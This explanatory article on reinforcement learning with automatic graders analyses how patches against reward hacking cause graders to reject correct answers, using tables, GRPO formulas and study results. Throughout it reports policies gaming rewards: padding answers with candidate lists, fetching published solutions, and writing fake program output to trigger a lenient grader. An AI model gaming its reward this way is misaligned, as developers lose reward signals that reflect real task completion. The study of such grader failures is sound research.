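# When fixes for reward hacking make graders reject correct answers

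## Graders, exploit patches and wrongly rejected answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. A language model is a program that writes text one word fragment at a time, and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how likely each fragment is to come next. During training, the model attempts problems, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and a separate program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers began with mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks, and found growing demand for tasks based on office work as well, such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets.

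In each round of training, the training program picks a problem, such as "What is the chance that a fair coin lands heads?", and runs the model on it several times. Engineers call the model in training the policy and each attempt a rollout. The policy chooses its words partly at random, so some rollouts reach the right answer and others do not. The grader checks each rollout against material from the task's author, usually a reference answer in mathematics or a suite of tests in programming, and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An update then makes the text of the better-rewarded rollouts more likely and the text of the others less likely. Group-relative methods, now the usual choice, use only the differences between a rollout's reward and those of other rollouts on the same problem, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets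 zero.

The update gets information about correctness only from the grader. Responses the grader accepts become more common and those it rejects become rarer, even when the grader is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this problem and, like many papers, calls the grader a verifier. It describes three kinds of grader, all of which make mistakes: rules that extract a final answer and compare it with the reference, test suites that run the submitted program, and other language models that judge the response.

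### Exploits and patches

An exploit is a way to obtain reward without doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the common term "reward hacking" for training that settles on unintended solutions because they bring a high reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes the practical result as higher scores without better performance on the task.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) call a grader hackable if a model can earn full reward without satisfying the instruction. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks. The models saw only the task description, not the grader's source code, and still found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%.

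The usual response to an exploit is to patch the grader, or the environment around it, in a way meant to block the exploit. A large training run may need hundreds of these patches. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of cooperating models, describes 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during one run. Some repaired broken tasks, but many closed leaks and exploits the policy had found. Each fix of the second kind changes what earns reward, and it can block honest solutions along with dishonest ones.

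### The boxed answer

In an invented example, a team trains a policy on school mathematics with a grader that scans the whole response and accepts it if any number in it equals the reference. For the coin problem, the reference is 1/2. The grader works well as long as each response contains one answer. But the policy sometimes lists several candidate values, and the grader accepts these responses more often than it should. Training therefore makes them more frequent. Eventually, many responses are long lists of numbers with no solution, and the reward is high.

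The engineers notice and write a patch. A response must now contain exactly one final answer inside a box, made with a typesetting command that mathematicians use for this purpose, and the contents of the box must match the reference character for character. The patch stops the lists from earning credit, but it also rejects a rollout that reasons correctly and puts "0.5" in the box when the reference is "1/2", because the two strings are different.

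In at least two projects, policies have exploited the reward by lengthening their answers. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trained models to answer questions using a simulated search engine, found in early experiments that the policy wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) rewarded the share of the reference's words that appeared in the answer, and their policy padded its answers with irrelevant material. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the policy could still exploit the reward by listing candidate answers within the limit, and the team finally switched to a language model as judge.

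The second half is familiar to practitioners. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from training runs on a small budget, warns that a string-matching grader marks 1/2 wrong when the reference answer is 0.5, and 12 wrong when it is 12.0, and so trains the model to match the grader's notation. Verma recommends asking for the answer in a box, not guessing at the answer when the box is missing or malformed, and comparing answers by value with a mathematics library. The invented patch includes only the first two steps. Even all three steps together can reject some correct answers. Verma's sample code returns nothing unless it finds exactly one box, so a response that boxes the same correct answer twice earns no credit.

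### Four outcomes and two rates

Every verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts below, which are also invented, are for the same 1,000 rollouts, 300 of them correct, graded first with the original grader and then with the patched one.

| | Correct answer (300) | Wrong or cheating answer (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts, reward 1 | True positive: 300 before the patch, 225 after | False positive: 350 before, 0 after |
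| Grader rejects, reward 0 | False negative: 0 before, 75 after | True negative: 350 before, 700 after |

A false positive is a wrong or cheating answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The patch removed all 350 false positives and created 75 false negatives.

The false-negative rate is the share of *correct answers* that the grader rejects, here 75 out of 300, or 25%. People easily confuse it with the share of *rejected answers* that are correct, here 75 out of 775, or about 10%. An audit that samples the grader's rejections measures only the second share, which changes with the policy's skill even when the grader stays the same. If the policy improves until 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct, the patched grader, with the same 25% false-negative rate, rejects 225 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. About 69% of its rejections are then mistakes,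 whereas an audit early in training would have found a reassuring figure of about 10%.

Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based mathematics graders that wrongly reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, and an audit of a different set of responses in which 38.5% of the rejected answers were in fact correct. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of correct answers and the second is a share of rejected ones. If a policy is right about 86% of the time, and its grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, then about 38% of the rejected answers will be correct. The share of correct answers a grader rejects may also change with the policy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics graders, reports that rule-based graders produce false negatives especially when the policy is strong.

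The two kinds of error can be combined into a single number, J, which equals one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. J measures how much signal about correctness the grader passes on. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0. In the example, the original grader accepts half of the wrong answers and has a J of 0.5, while the patched one has a J of 0.75. Even the careless patch is an improvement by this measure, but comparing by value would have raised J to 1 and rejected the lists just as well.

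J does not measure whether errors are random or systematic. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its format, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that property. The false negatives in the example are systematic because the grader always rejects a rollout that ends in a decimal and never rejects one that ends in the matching fraction.

All of these counts depend on what "correct" means, which is open to disagreement. If the prompt asked for a box and the policy left it out, a designer who regards the box as part of the task will say the grader was right to give zero, while one who cares only about the mathematics will call it a false negative. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that the intended reward is already a choice. If it is meant to cover valid reasoning, then a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive. The boxed 0.5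 is a clearer case, since it broke no instruction the policy had received.

### Three kinds of tightening

Patches that cause false negatives tend to tighten the output format, the rules for equivalence, or the tests and restrictions that a solution must satisfy.

Format rules specify where and how an answer must appear, such as in a box, only once, on the last line, or after a certain phrase. They make extraction unambiguous and stop a model from earning credit by scattering guesses through its response. However, they can also cause graders to reject correct answers that are in the wrong place.

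Equivalence rules decide when two differently written answers count as the same. Exact string matching is the strictest, and comparison by mathematical value is much looser. *Where the Verifier Fails*, a 2026 audit of mathematics graders, rewrites correct answers in ways that preserve their meaning, so any rejection is provably a false negative and no human has to adjudicate. Strict matching can also harm learning outside mathematics. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), which trained models to use a search engine, rewarding exact matches led to worse test results than rewarding answers that either contained the reference answer or overlapped with it. The paper tentatively suggests that exact matching is too strict for open-ended questions. But Wu and colleagues saw padding under a loose reward, and the two results together suggest that neither strict nor loose matching is safe as a general policy.

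The typical patch for programming tasks and for agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) is to add tests and restrictions. Someone finds that a bogus solution passes and writes another test to catch it, but the new test may be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists several such tests that a judge had endorsed but that rejected the task's own reference solution. One, for the web framework Django, required a function to decode certain characters when its job is to encode them.

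Restrictions forbid a method instead of checking a result. In tasks that ask for a program written from scratch in Rust, the *Avalon-M1* engineers banned "unsafe" features because their other checks could not detect what such code did. The ban was reasonable, but it would also fail an honest program that used those features for speed. Penalties for suspected cheating can also reject correct answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model to examine submissions that had already passed the tests and give zero reward to those it classed as successful hacks. An honest solution flagged by mistake would be a false negative.

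### Why a falling reward hides the damage

A patch that makes a grader reject correct answers may not cause a surprise in the training curves, as most grader faults do. Engineers who close an exploit expect the average reward to drop, because the exploit was inflating it. In the invented example, the average falls from 0.65 to 0.225, whereas a patch that compared answers by value would have brought it to 0.30. Either drop looks like a successful repair, and nobody can predict the right figure without knowing how many of the old successes were legitimate.

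The gap can be far smaller than that in practice. *Avalon-M1* describes a set of programming tasks in which 24 of 66 sessions fetched the published solution, or the repository that held it, from the internet. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. If blocking the downloads had left the 24 sessions doing no better than the others, the overall average would have dropped from about 0.24 to 0.05. A block that also rejected half of the honest successes would have brought it to about 0.025. Few people would investigate the extra two or three hundredths when the average had already fallen by four fifths.

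A rejected correct answer and a wrong answer both appear in the log as a zero, so someone has to read the rollouts to tell them apart. The *Beam* engineers used model judges for part of this work. For groups with no successful rollout, the judges assessed whether the cause was real difficulty, an unclear task, a broken environment or a grading failure.

Priorities in the field also draw attention away from wrongly rejected answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". This requirement only rules out false positives, so a grader that rejected every answer would meet it.

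Zhong and colleagues nearly built such a grader by accident. They had one model attack graders, a second patch them and, in some cases, a third check that honest solutions still passed. In one set of tasks, which ask for fast programs for graphics processors, this check only ran the reference solution. The patches blocked a standard function for loading custom code, which the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never called that function, so it kept passing. By the final round, the attacks they had collected and the honest attempts of two strong models all succeeded 0% of the time. The original grader had accepted 98% and 90% of the two models' honest attempts. Relaxing two of the defences restored honest success to 98% and 92%, and the attacks still failed.

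On a second set of tasks, where a model solved each patched task afresh, the damage was milder, but the share of honest attempts that the graders accepted still fell from 76.1% before hardening to 65.2% after. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoided losses of that size on command-line tasks. They also replayed a stored collection of legitimate solutions against each patch before accepting it. Honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points of their starting level, while attacks succeeded far less often.

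## How rejected correct answers weaken the training signal

If a grader rejects a correct answer and every other rollout in the group for that problem, the policy learns nothing from the group. If the grader accepts at least one other rollout, the update makes the rejected answer less likely, just as it would a wrong one.

### The group-relative advantage

Both effects follow from the formula behind Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known group-relative method. The policy makes G attempts at a problem, the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and the training program computes an "advantage" for each rollout i:

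Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each rollout, the program also computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage and averages the results over the group. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

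If all eight rollouts in a group receive 0, their mean is 0 and each reward minus the mean is 0, so the program multiplies every gradient by zero. The same happens if all eight receive 1. Only a group with mixed rewards changes the policy.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. A perfect grader gives each correct one an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader rejects one of the correct answers, the other's advantage rises to +2.65, while the rejected answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are 0, so all eight advantages are also 0.

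### Why the signal scales with J

To see why J measures signal, suppose the grader accepts each wrong answer with probability FP and rejects each correct one with probability FN, regardless of the problem or the answer's wording. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one receives FP. The difference is 1 − FN − FP, which is J.

Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as FP + J × r\*, where r\* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves the problem with probability s, the average reward across rollouts is FP + J × s. Subtracting this average removes FP and leaves J × (r\* − s). With a perfect grader, it would leave r\* − s, so the average update points in the right direction but is only J times as large.

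This result is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), an analysis of training under random reward errors, shows that in ordinary GRPO the errors also affect the signal by changing the standard deviation of the rewards. A grader that rejects 40% of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.6. With this grader and groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers falls to 62% of its error-free size if the policy's true success rate is 0.05, 65% if it is 0.2, and 48% if it is 0.9. On easy problems, the false rejections increase the standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the signal further.

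The derivation assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. This is rarely true of real graders, and certainly not true of the boxed-answer patch.

### Groups of eight with 40% of correct answers rejected

An average over many groups doesn't show how often a single group gets no reward at all. If each rollout is correct with probability s, a perfect grader gives all eight rollouts in a group zero reward with probability (1 − s)⁸. A grader that rejects 40% of correct answers rewards each rollout with probability 0.6s, which raises the probability of an all-zero group to (1 − 0.6s)⁸.

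| True success rate | All-zero groups, perfect grader | All-zero groups, 40% grader | Mixed groups, perfect grader | Mixed groups, 40% grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 78% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 36% | 83% | 64% |
| 0.9 | about 0% | 0.2% | 57% | 99% |

On the two harder problems, false negatives eliminate groups that the policy would have learned from. At a success rate of 0.05, they eliminate more than a third of those groups.

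On the easy problem, the number of mixed groups goes up, but much of the new contrast punishes correct answers. In 43% of the groups, all eight answers are correct, and a perfect grader would leave the policy unchanged. The grader that rejects 40% of correct answers splits 98% of these groups into accepted and rejected answers, so the update favours some correct answers over others by chance. Across all groups on this problem, about 78% of the rejected answers are correct. Wrong answers still score lower on average, so the policy moves in the right direction, but the updates are much noisier.

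These figures also assume that the grader errs independently on each rollout. If it instead rejects every correct answer on 40% of problems and none on the rest, the false-negative rate is still 40%, but there are more all-zero groups. Their share rises from 36% to 50% at a success rate of 0.2, and from 0.2% to 40% at a success rate of 0.9.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) offers some evidence on which case is closer to practice. Xin sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The grader's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean that the grader was wrong about either every answer in a group or none of them. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin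 warns that some of the correlation may come from shared difficulty, since problems with different error rates produce a correlation in the pooled data even if errors on each problem are independent.

In the same data, the choice of grader made little difference. Xin scored the groups with four rule-based graders, from exact string matching to a comparison that treats fractions and decimals as equal. Switching between two of them changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The model mostly wrote clean, boxed answers on which all four graders agreed, so in this case exact matching was little worse than the looser rules. Under each grader, 65% to 67% of the groups had the same reward for every answer, but this is weak evidence about false negatives, because a mixture of very easy and very hard problems has the same effect even with a perfect grader.

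### Measurements during training

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how much signal was lost in training runs where Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based grader, supplied the rewards. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems from the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. Each run passed over the problems 12 times, with 8 rollouts per problem. Two larger language models also judged the rollouts, as a slower but more trusted check that did not affect the training. The team counted a rejection as a false negative only if both judges found the answer correct. In an earlier check of 200 answers labelled this way, human reviewers found one mistake.

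On average, the grader wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts at each step. The false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that were rejected, so it must have been higher. If half of the rollouts were correct, for example, it would have been 40%, as in the table above.

Early in training, the grader marked every rollout wrong for 50% of problems, whereas the oracle did so for only 35%. About three in ten of the groups the grader rejected entirely therefore contained at least one correct answer. The gap in usable groups narrowed later. This may be partly because once a policy solves a problem most of the time, the grader will usually accept at least one answer, even if it rejects many others. The grader still makes mistakes, but the false negatives are now in mixed groups, where they train the policy against correct answers.

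By the end of training, the grader had wrongly rejected at least one rollout for 46.7% of problems with the first model and 50.5% with the second. These shares are cumulative, so they could not have fallen during training, but they may also have grown because the models explored more varied answer formats, as Xu and colleagues suggest. The choice of problems probably also raised all of these figures, because the team picked problems with low pass rates, and a grader that rejects correct answers lowers pass rates.

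### A theorem about slower learning

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They compare training with a perfect grader to training with a grader that has false negatives. For each step, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy before and after the step, which they call step-wise learnability. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They conclude that the policy trained with the perfect grader moves further at every step.

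The proof starts from a known formula for GRPO updates, in which the distance moved depends on two success rates, b before the step and a after it. For the run with false negatives, "success" means an answer that the faulty grader accepts. The team argues that the distance grows when both rates rise by the same amount, provided that a is greater than b but less than twice b. They then raise both rates from the faulty run's values to the perfect run's values and conclude that the distance must be larger for the perfect run.

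This argument has several weak points:

- The slide reaches the right values only if both runs improve by the same amount during the step. The paper does not state this condition, and it excludes the very thing the theorem is supposed to explain, which is a run with false negatives falling behind.
- The paper takes it as given that the perfect run always has the higher success rate. This is true by definition when two graders score the same policy. But the theorem compares two different policies, and the one with the faulty grader may learn which formats the grader accepts and catch up.
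- The success rate must not double in one step. That is reasonable for an average over many problems but may fail on a hard problem, where a policy can go from 1% to 3%. The paper assumes this only for the perfect run, although the proof also needs it along the slide to the lower rates of the other.
- One step of the algebra drops two second-derivative terms that are not zero in general.

KL divergence measures how far a policy moves, not whether it improves, and an update that punishes correct answers also moves the policy. Even a sound proof would therefore show less than it seems to about whether false negatives slow learning. The measurements of all-zero groups are better evidence that they do.

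### Random errors: slower learning toward the same goal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a more useful theory for random errors, which strike correct answers by chance. In its simplest form, a policy gives a wrong answer to a problem with probability p. Averaged over many rollouts, GRPO changes p at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader gives. Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out; if it is 0, nothing changes on average; if it is below 0, wrong answers take over. A grader that accepts no wrong answers has a J above 0 unless it rejects every correct one. In this theory, then, random false negatives alone can slow learning but cannot reverse it.

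Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a run with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as one with a perfect grader. Their printed equation for this inverts J, but the example does not. The factor of two is approximate because σ also depends on the error rates.

The delay also grows as the policy improves. According to the theory, the remaining error late in training shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with no false negatives, where t is the number of steps, but only in proportion to 1/t with any fixed rate of random false negatives. To halve its remaining error, a run without false negatives must increase its total number of steps by about 41%, while a run with them must double it. The difference arises because rewards are divided by their spread, σ. When the policy is nearly perfect, a perfect grader gives almost every answer a reward of 1, so σ is tiny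 and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences. If the grader keeps rejecting correct answers, σ stays large and those differences are magnified less.

The team tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, again with groups of eight, and randomly flipping test results. The original model solved about 13% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps, a run with unaltered test results reached 20.8%, while a run that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones reached 16.0%. At a J of 0 the model barely improved, and at −0.1 its score fell to 0.16%. The direction of learning therefore matched the prediction. At equal J, false positives did somewhat more damage than false negatives. The runs ended too early to show whether the noisy ones would catch up, and the team leaves that question open.

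J also doesn't fully predict how much random error a model can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was higher in its case (0.4, compared with 0.2 for Qwen).

### Systematic errors: avoidable or not

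A policy can learn to avoid systematic grading errors but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this difference on a task where they knew every right answer, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and 4 rollouts per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader.

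They then added one kind of error at a time. Some graders rejected correct answers at random. Others rejected correct answers that contained a typesetting marker that opens a displayed formula, or correct answers that lacked it. A third group accepted wrong answers that were close to the right value or contained a particular word. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved in one attempt.

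| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
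| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false negatives, much like random ones, delay training but leave the final result about the same. The Qwen results support this, but the OLMo results do so only partly, since randomly rejecting half the correct answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points and rejecting answers without the marker lowered it by 8.9.

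Systematic false negatives can be less harmful than random ones because the policy can learn to avoid them. OLMo lost only half a point when the grader rejected answers with the marker. Some rollouts in a group used the marker and others did not, so the policy learned from the rewards to leave it out. The false-negative rate then fell, and training continued almost normally. A random false-negative rate of 50% stays at 50% however the policy writes its answers.

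The systematic false positives were much more harmful. Training stalled at a mediocre level or, with "python", collapsed because the model learned to write imitation program output containing arbitrary numbers. When the team also made the grader reject a format, the outcome was about the same as with the false positives alone. A patch that tightens the format but leaves such an exploit open may therefore help very little.

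In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so the false-negative rate started close to 100%. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but after a longer delay, once they had found ways around the language check.

The same paper also argues that false negatives can stop progress altogether. If a grader rejects every answer to every problem in some domain, "training on that domain can do no more than plateau". This is consistent with the finding that even a false-negative rate near 100% only delays progress, because the effect depends on the rate for each problem. In the English test, the grader would accept some correct answers to each problem, and the models occasionally produced one. That answer created a mixed group, and the policy could learn from the contrast. In the rejected domain, the grader accepts no answers, so every group is all-zero.

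J works the same way. Suppose the rejected domain makes up a tenth of the training problems and the grader is perfect on the rest. If the policy is equally good at both, the overall false-negative rate is 10% and J is 0.9, which looks good. But J is 0 on the rejected problems, and the theory of Rad and colleagues, which treats each problem separately, predicts that the policy will learn nothing from them.

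Gupta and Joshi list this plateau among the outcomes of training, but Egashira and colleagues argued for it without running the experiment. Their argument is convincing for the direct training signal. A real policy might still improve somewhat in the rejected domain, because it uses the same weights for all problems and may carry over skills from other domains.

After a grader is patched, the policy can still learn to give answers the new grader accepts if it already produces a correct one at least occasionally. For example, if the grader accepts only "1/2", a policy that sometimes writes "1/2" and sometimes "0.5" can learn to prefer the fraction, though with some delay. But if no correct program can pass a test, the policy has no rewarded correct answers to learn from.

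### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

"Rate, not fate" applies to runs that can continue indefinitely, but real runs have a budget. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a larger model, OLMo3-32B, their budget limited them to 250 steps instead of 500. The delayed runs ended further behind the ideal one than in the main experiment, which the team attributes to the shorter training.

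The learning rate can make a deadline even harder to meet. These experiments used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates toward zero by the end of the run. A policy that uses its early updates to learn which format to avoid has only small updates left for learning arithmetic. This may partly explain why OLMo finished well short of its clean score in two of the tests.

Xu and colleagues also found lower final scores when the grader rejected correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.8% on four mathematics benchmarks after training with the rule-based grader alone, and 54.5% when a small model overturned the grader's wrong rejections during training. Nearly all of the difference came from one benchmark with hard-to-grade answers, where the scores were 58.6% and 68.7%. On the other three, the scores differed by about one point in either direction. In this case the false negatives mainly reduced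 the model's skill on the kinds of problem where graders make mistakes.

A second cause of permanent loss is a KL penalty. Many training programs subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference model. False negatives weaken only the push from the reward, so the policy settles closer to the reference model, and more training does not move it. Rad and colleagues derive such a balance point for GRPO, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise finds that random errors lead to a worse final policy when the penalty is fixed.

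How much rejecting correct answers matters depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. In the simplest case, where training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence and grading errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). If the reference model is right 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. With a β of 0.25, a perfect grader then leads to a success rate of 93%, and a grader with a J of 0.6 leads to 73%. With a β of 0.001, the value that Xu and colleagues used, both rates are so close to 100% that the difference is negligible. Their lower scores are therefore more likely to result from the limited number of training steps, or from problems on which the grader accepted no answers, than from the penalty.

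Groups whose rewards are all zero also still affect the policy when training uses a KL penalty. As Xin points out, a zero advantage removes only the reward's part of the gradient, and the penalty still applies. When the grader rejects a whole group of correct answers, the penalty therefore pulls the policy back toward the reference model, with no reward gradient to counter it.

The loss varies widely between models. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the *Noise-corrected GRPO* experiments, which used a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty. Those runs also left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test raised the score under noisy grading by about 6 points, so part of the loss may have come from the training setup rather than the grader.

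## Which problems drop out of training

A false-negative rate is an average over many problems, and a grader's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across them. Exact matching does little harm when the answer is 7, because there is hardly any other way to write it. But if a question asks for the possible values of k and the reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5), many solvers will write "k < −5", which exact matching rejects. Xu and colleagues include this pair in their catalogue of wrongly rejected answers. If the grader rejects every natural way of writing the correct answer, the policy gets zero reward however able it is and learns nothing from the problem.

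A patch can therefore change which problems the policy learns from. In an invented training set, 60% of problems have whole-number answers, 25% have fractions, and 15% have intervals or sets. Each problem gets a group of eight rollouts, and each rollout has a 20% chance of being correct. The patch introduces exact matching, which accepts every correct whole number, a random half of the correct fractions, and no intervals or sets.

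| Type of answer | Share of problems | Mixed groups before the patch | Mixed groups after | Share of all mixed groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number | 60% | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Fraction | 25% | 83% | 57% | 22% |
| Interval or set | 15% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

The overall false-negative rate is 27.5%. If that rate applied to every problem, 71% of groups would still have mixed rewards. Because the errors are clustered, only 64% do, and none of those groups involve intervals or sets.

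### Evidence that errors cluster

Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors in the same group, which suggests that the errors cluster. The correlation was 0.69 for roots, 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and 0.47 for fractions, but about zero for answers with a unit written as text. This is probably because a policy may include the unit in one rollout and omit it in the next, whereas an answer that is an interval will usually be an interval in all eight rollouts.

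Some of the correlation may come from shared difficulty, which changing a matching rule can't fix. Xin also calculated the correlation from rule-based graders' verdicts, without human labels, so some of the "errors" may be wrong answers that the grader correctly rejected.

Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the rejected answers in their audit were correct. They sampled four answers per problem, and the 226,000 rejections covered 95,000 problems. If every rejection had the same independent chance of being a mistake, at least 60% of these problems would have had a correct answer rejected. The actual figure was 42%, so the mistakes were concentrated on fewer problems than this rough calculation predicts.

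The share of rejections that were mistakes also varied by source and was highest, at over 50%, for CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems. This share depends partly on how often the model was right.

The clearest evidence that wrong rejections cluster by difficulty comes from graders that have no reference answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the same 15 models solved it. GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, according to the figures that Gupta and Joshi quote from the study.

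The judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the given one, so they rejected correct answers when their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. A judge that always picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question will reject every correct answer to it. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions.

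Adding a judge of this kind to catch exploits could therefore remove the training signal from many hard problems. The figures don't apply to graders that compare answers with a key, because those graders don't have to solve the problem.

Clustered errors are not always more harmful than scattered ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes experiments that corrupted the rewards of whole groups at random. Qwen3-8B stayed within one percentage point of the clean run at noise rates of up to 20%, and was 2.0 points behind at 30%. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual rewards in the same study lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. But random noise normally affects different problems on each pass through the data, so the policy gets another chance at each one, whereas a grader that cannot recognise an interval fails on the same problems every time.

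### Broken problems look like hard ones

Training teams often discard problems that give no signal. DAPO does this during training by dropping groups of answers that all receive the same reward and sampling others to fill the batch. Other teams measure each problem's pass rate in advance and remove those that a model never solves. Both methods save computing time, but neither distinguishes a problem that is too hard from one whose grader is broken.

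Suppose that 5% of tasks have a grader that rejects every answer, and that the model never solves 10% of the sound tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, 50 are broken, and 95 of the other 950 are sound but unsolved. The model therefore never solves 145 tasks, of which 50, or about a third, are broken. In general, if b is the share of broken tasks and u is the share of sound tasks that go unsolved, the broken share of the never-solved tasks is

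b / (b + (1 − b) × u)

This share rises as the policy improves. If u falls to 2%, the model never solves 69 tasks, and 72% of them are broken.

A filter that drops tasks the model never solves will remove all 50 broken ones, but it will label them as too hard, so nobody has a reason to repair them. If a patch broke them, removing them also hides the damage, because the average reward rises again.

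*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, treats a zero pass rate mainly as a sign of difficulty. The team worried that a weak model would label hard problems as unsolvable, so they had a stronger model attempt each problem 16 times, then removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved. This left 38,000 of 501,000 problems. Using a stronger model reduces the number of sound problems lost, but the filter still removes any problem whose grader rejects every answer.

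By contrast, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends dropping problems that a strong model consistently fails, because the reference answer is often wrong. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of difficult problems, includes a check for this. It starts with problems that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times and keeps only those where at least one of two much stronger models reproduced the reference answer. A match shows that a solver can reach the reference answer, but not that the grader will accept other correct forms of it. The check also discards sound problems that the stronger models cannot solve.

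### What a pass-rate filter leaves behind

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how many never-solved tasks are flawed in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks based on real software projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem in the code and writes a fix, and hidden tests determine the reward. The team used language models to look for tests that required something the description did not mention. They counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected an alternative fix that these language models judged reasonable.

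In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from a separate project gave a similar contrast, 61% and 21%. The team also cites an OpenAI audit that found such tests in most of the benchmark tasks that models often fail.

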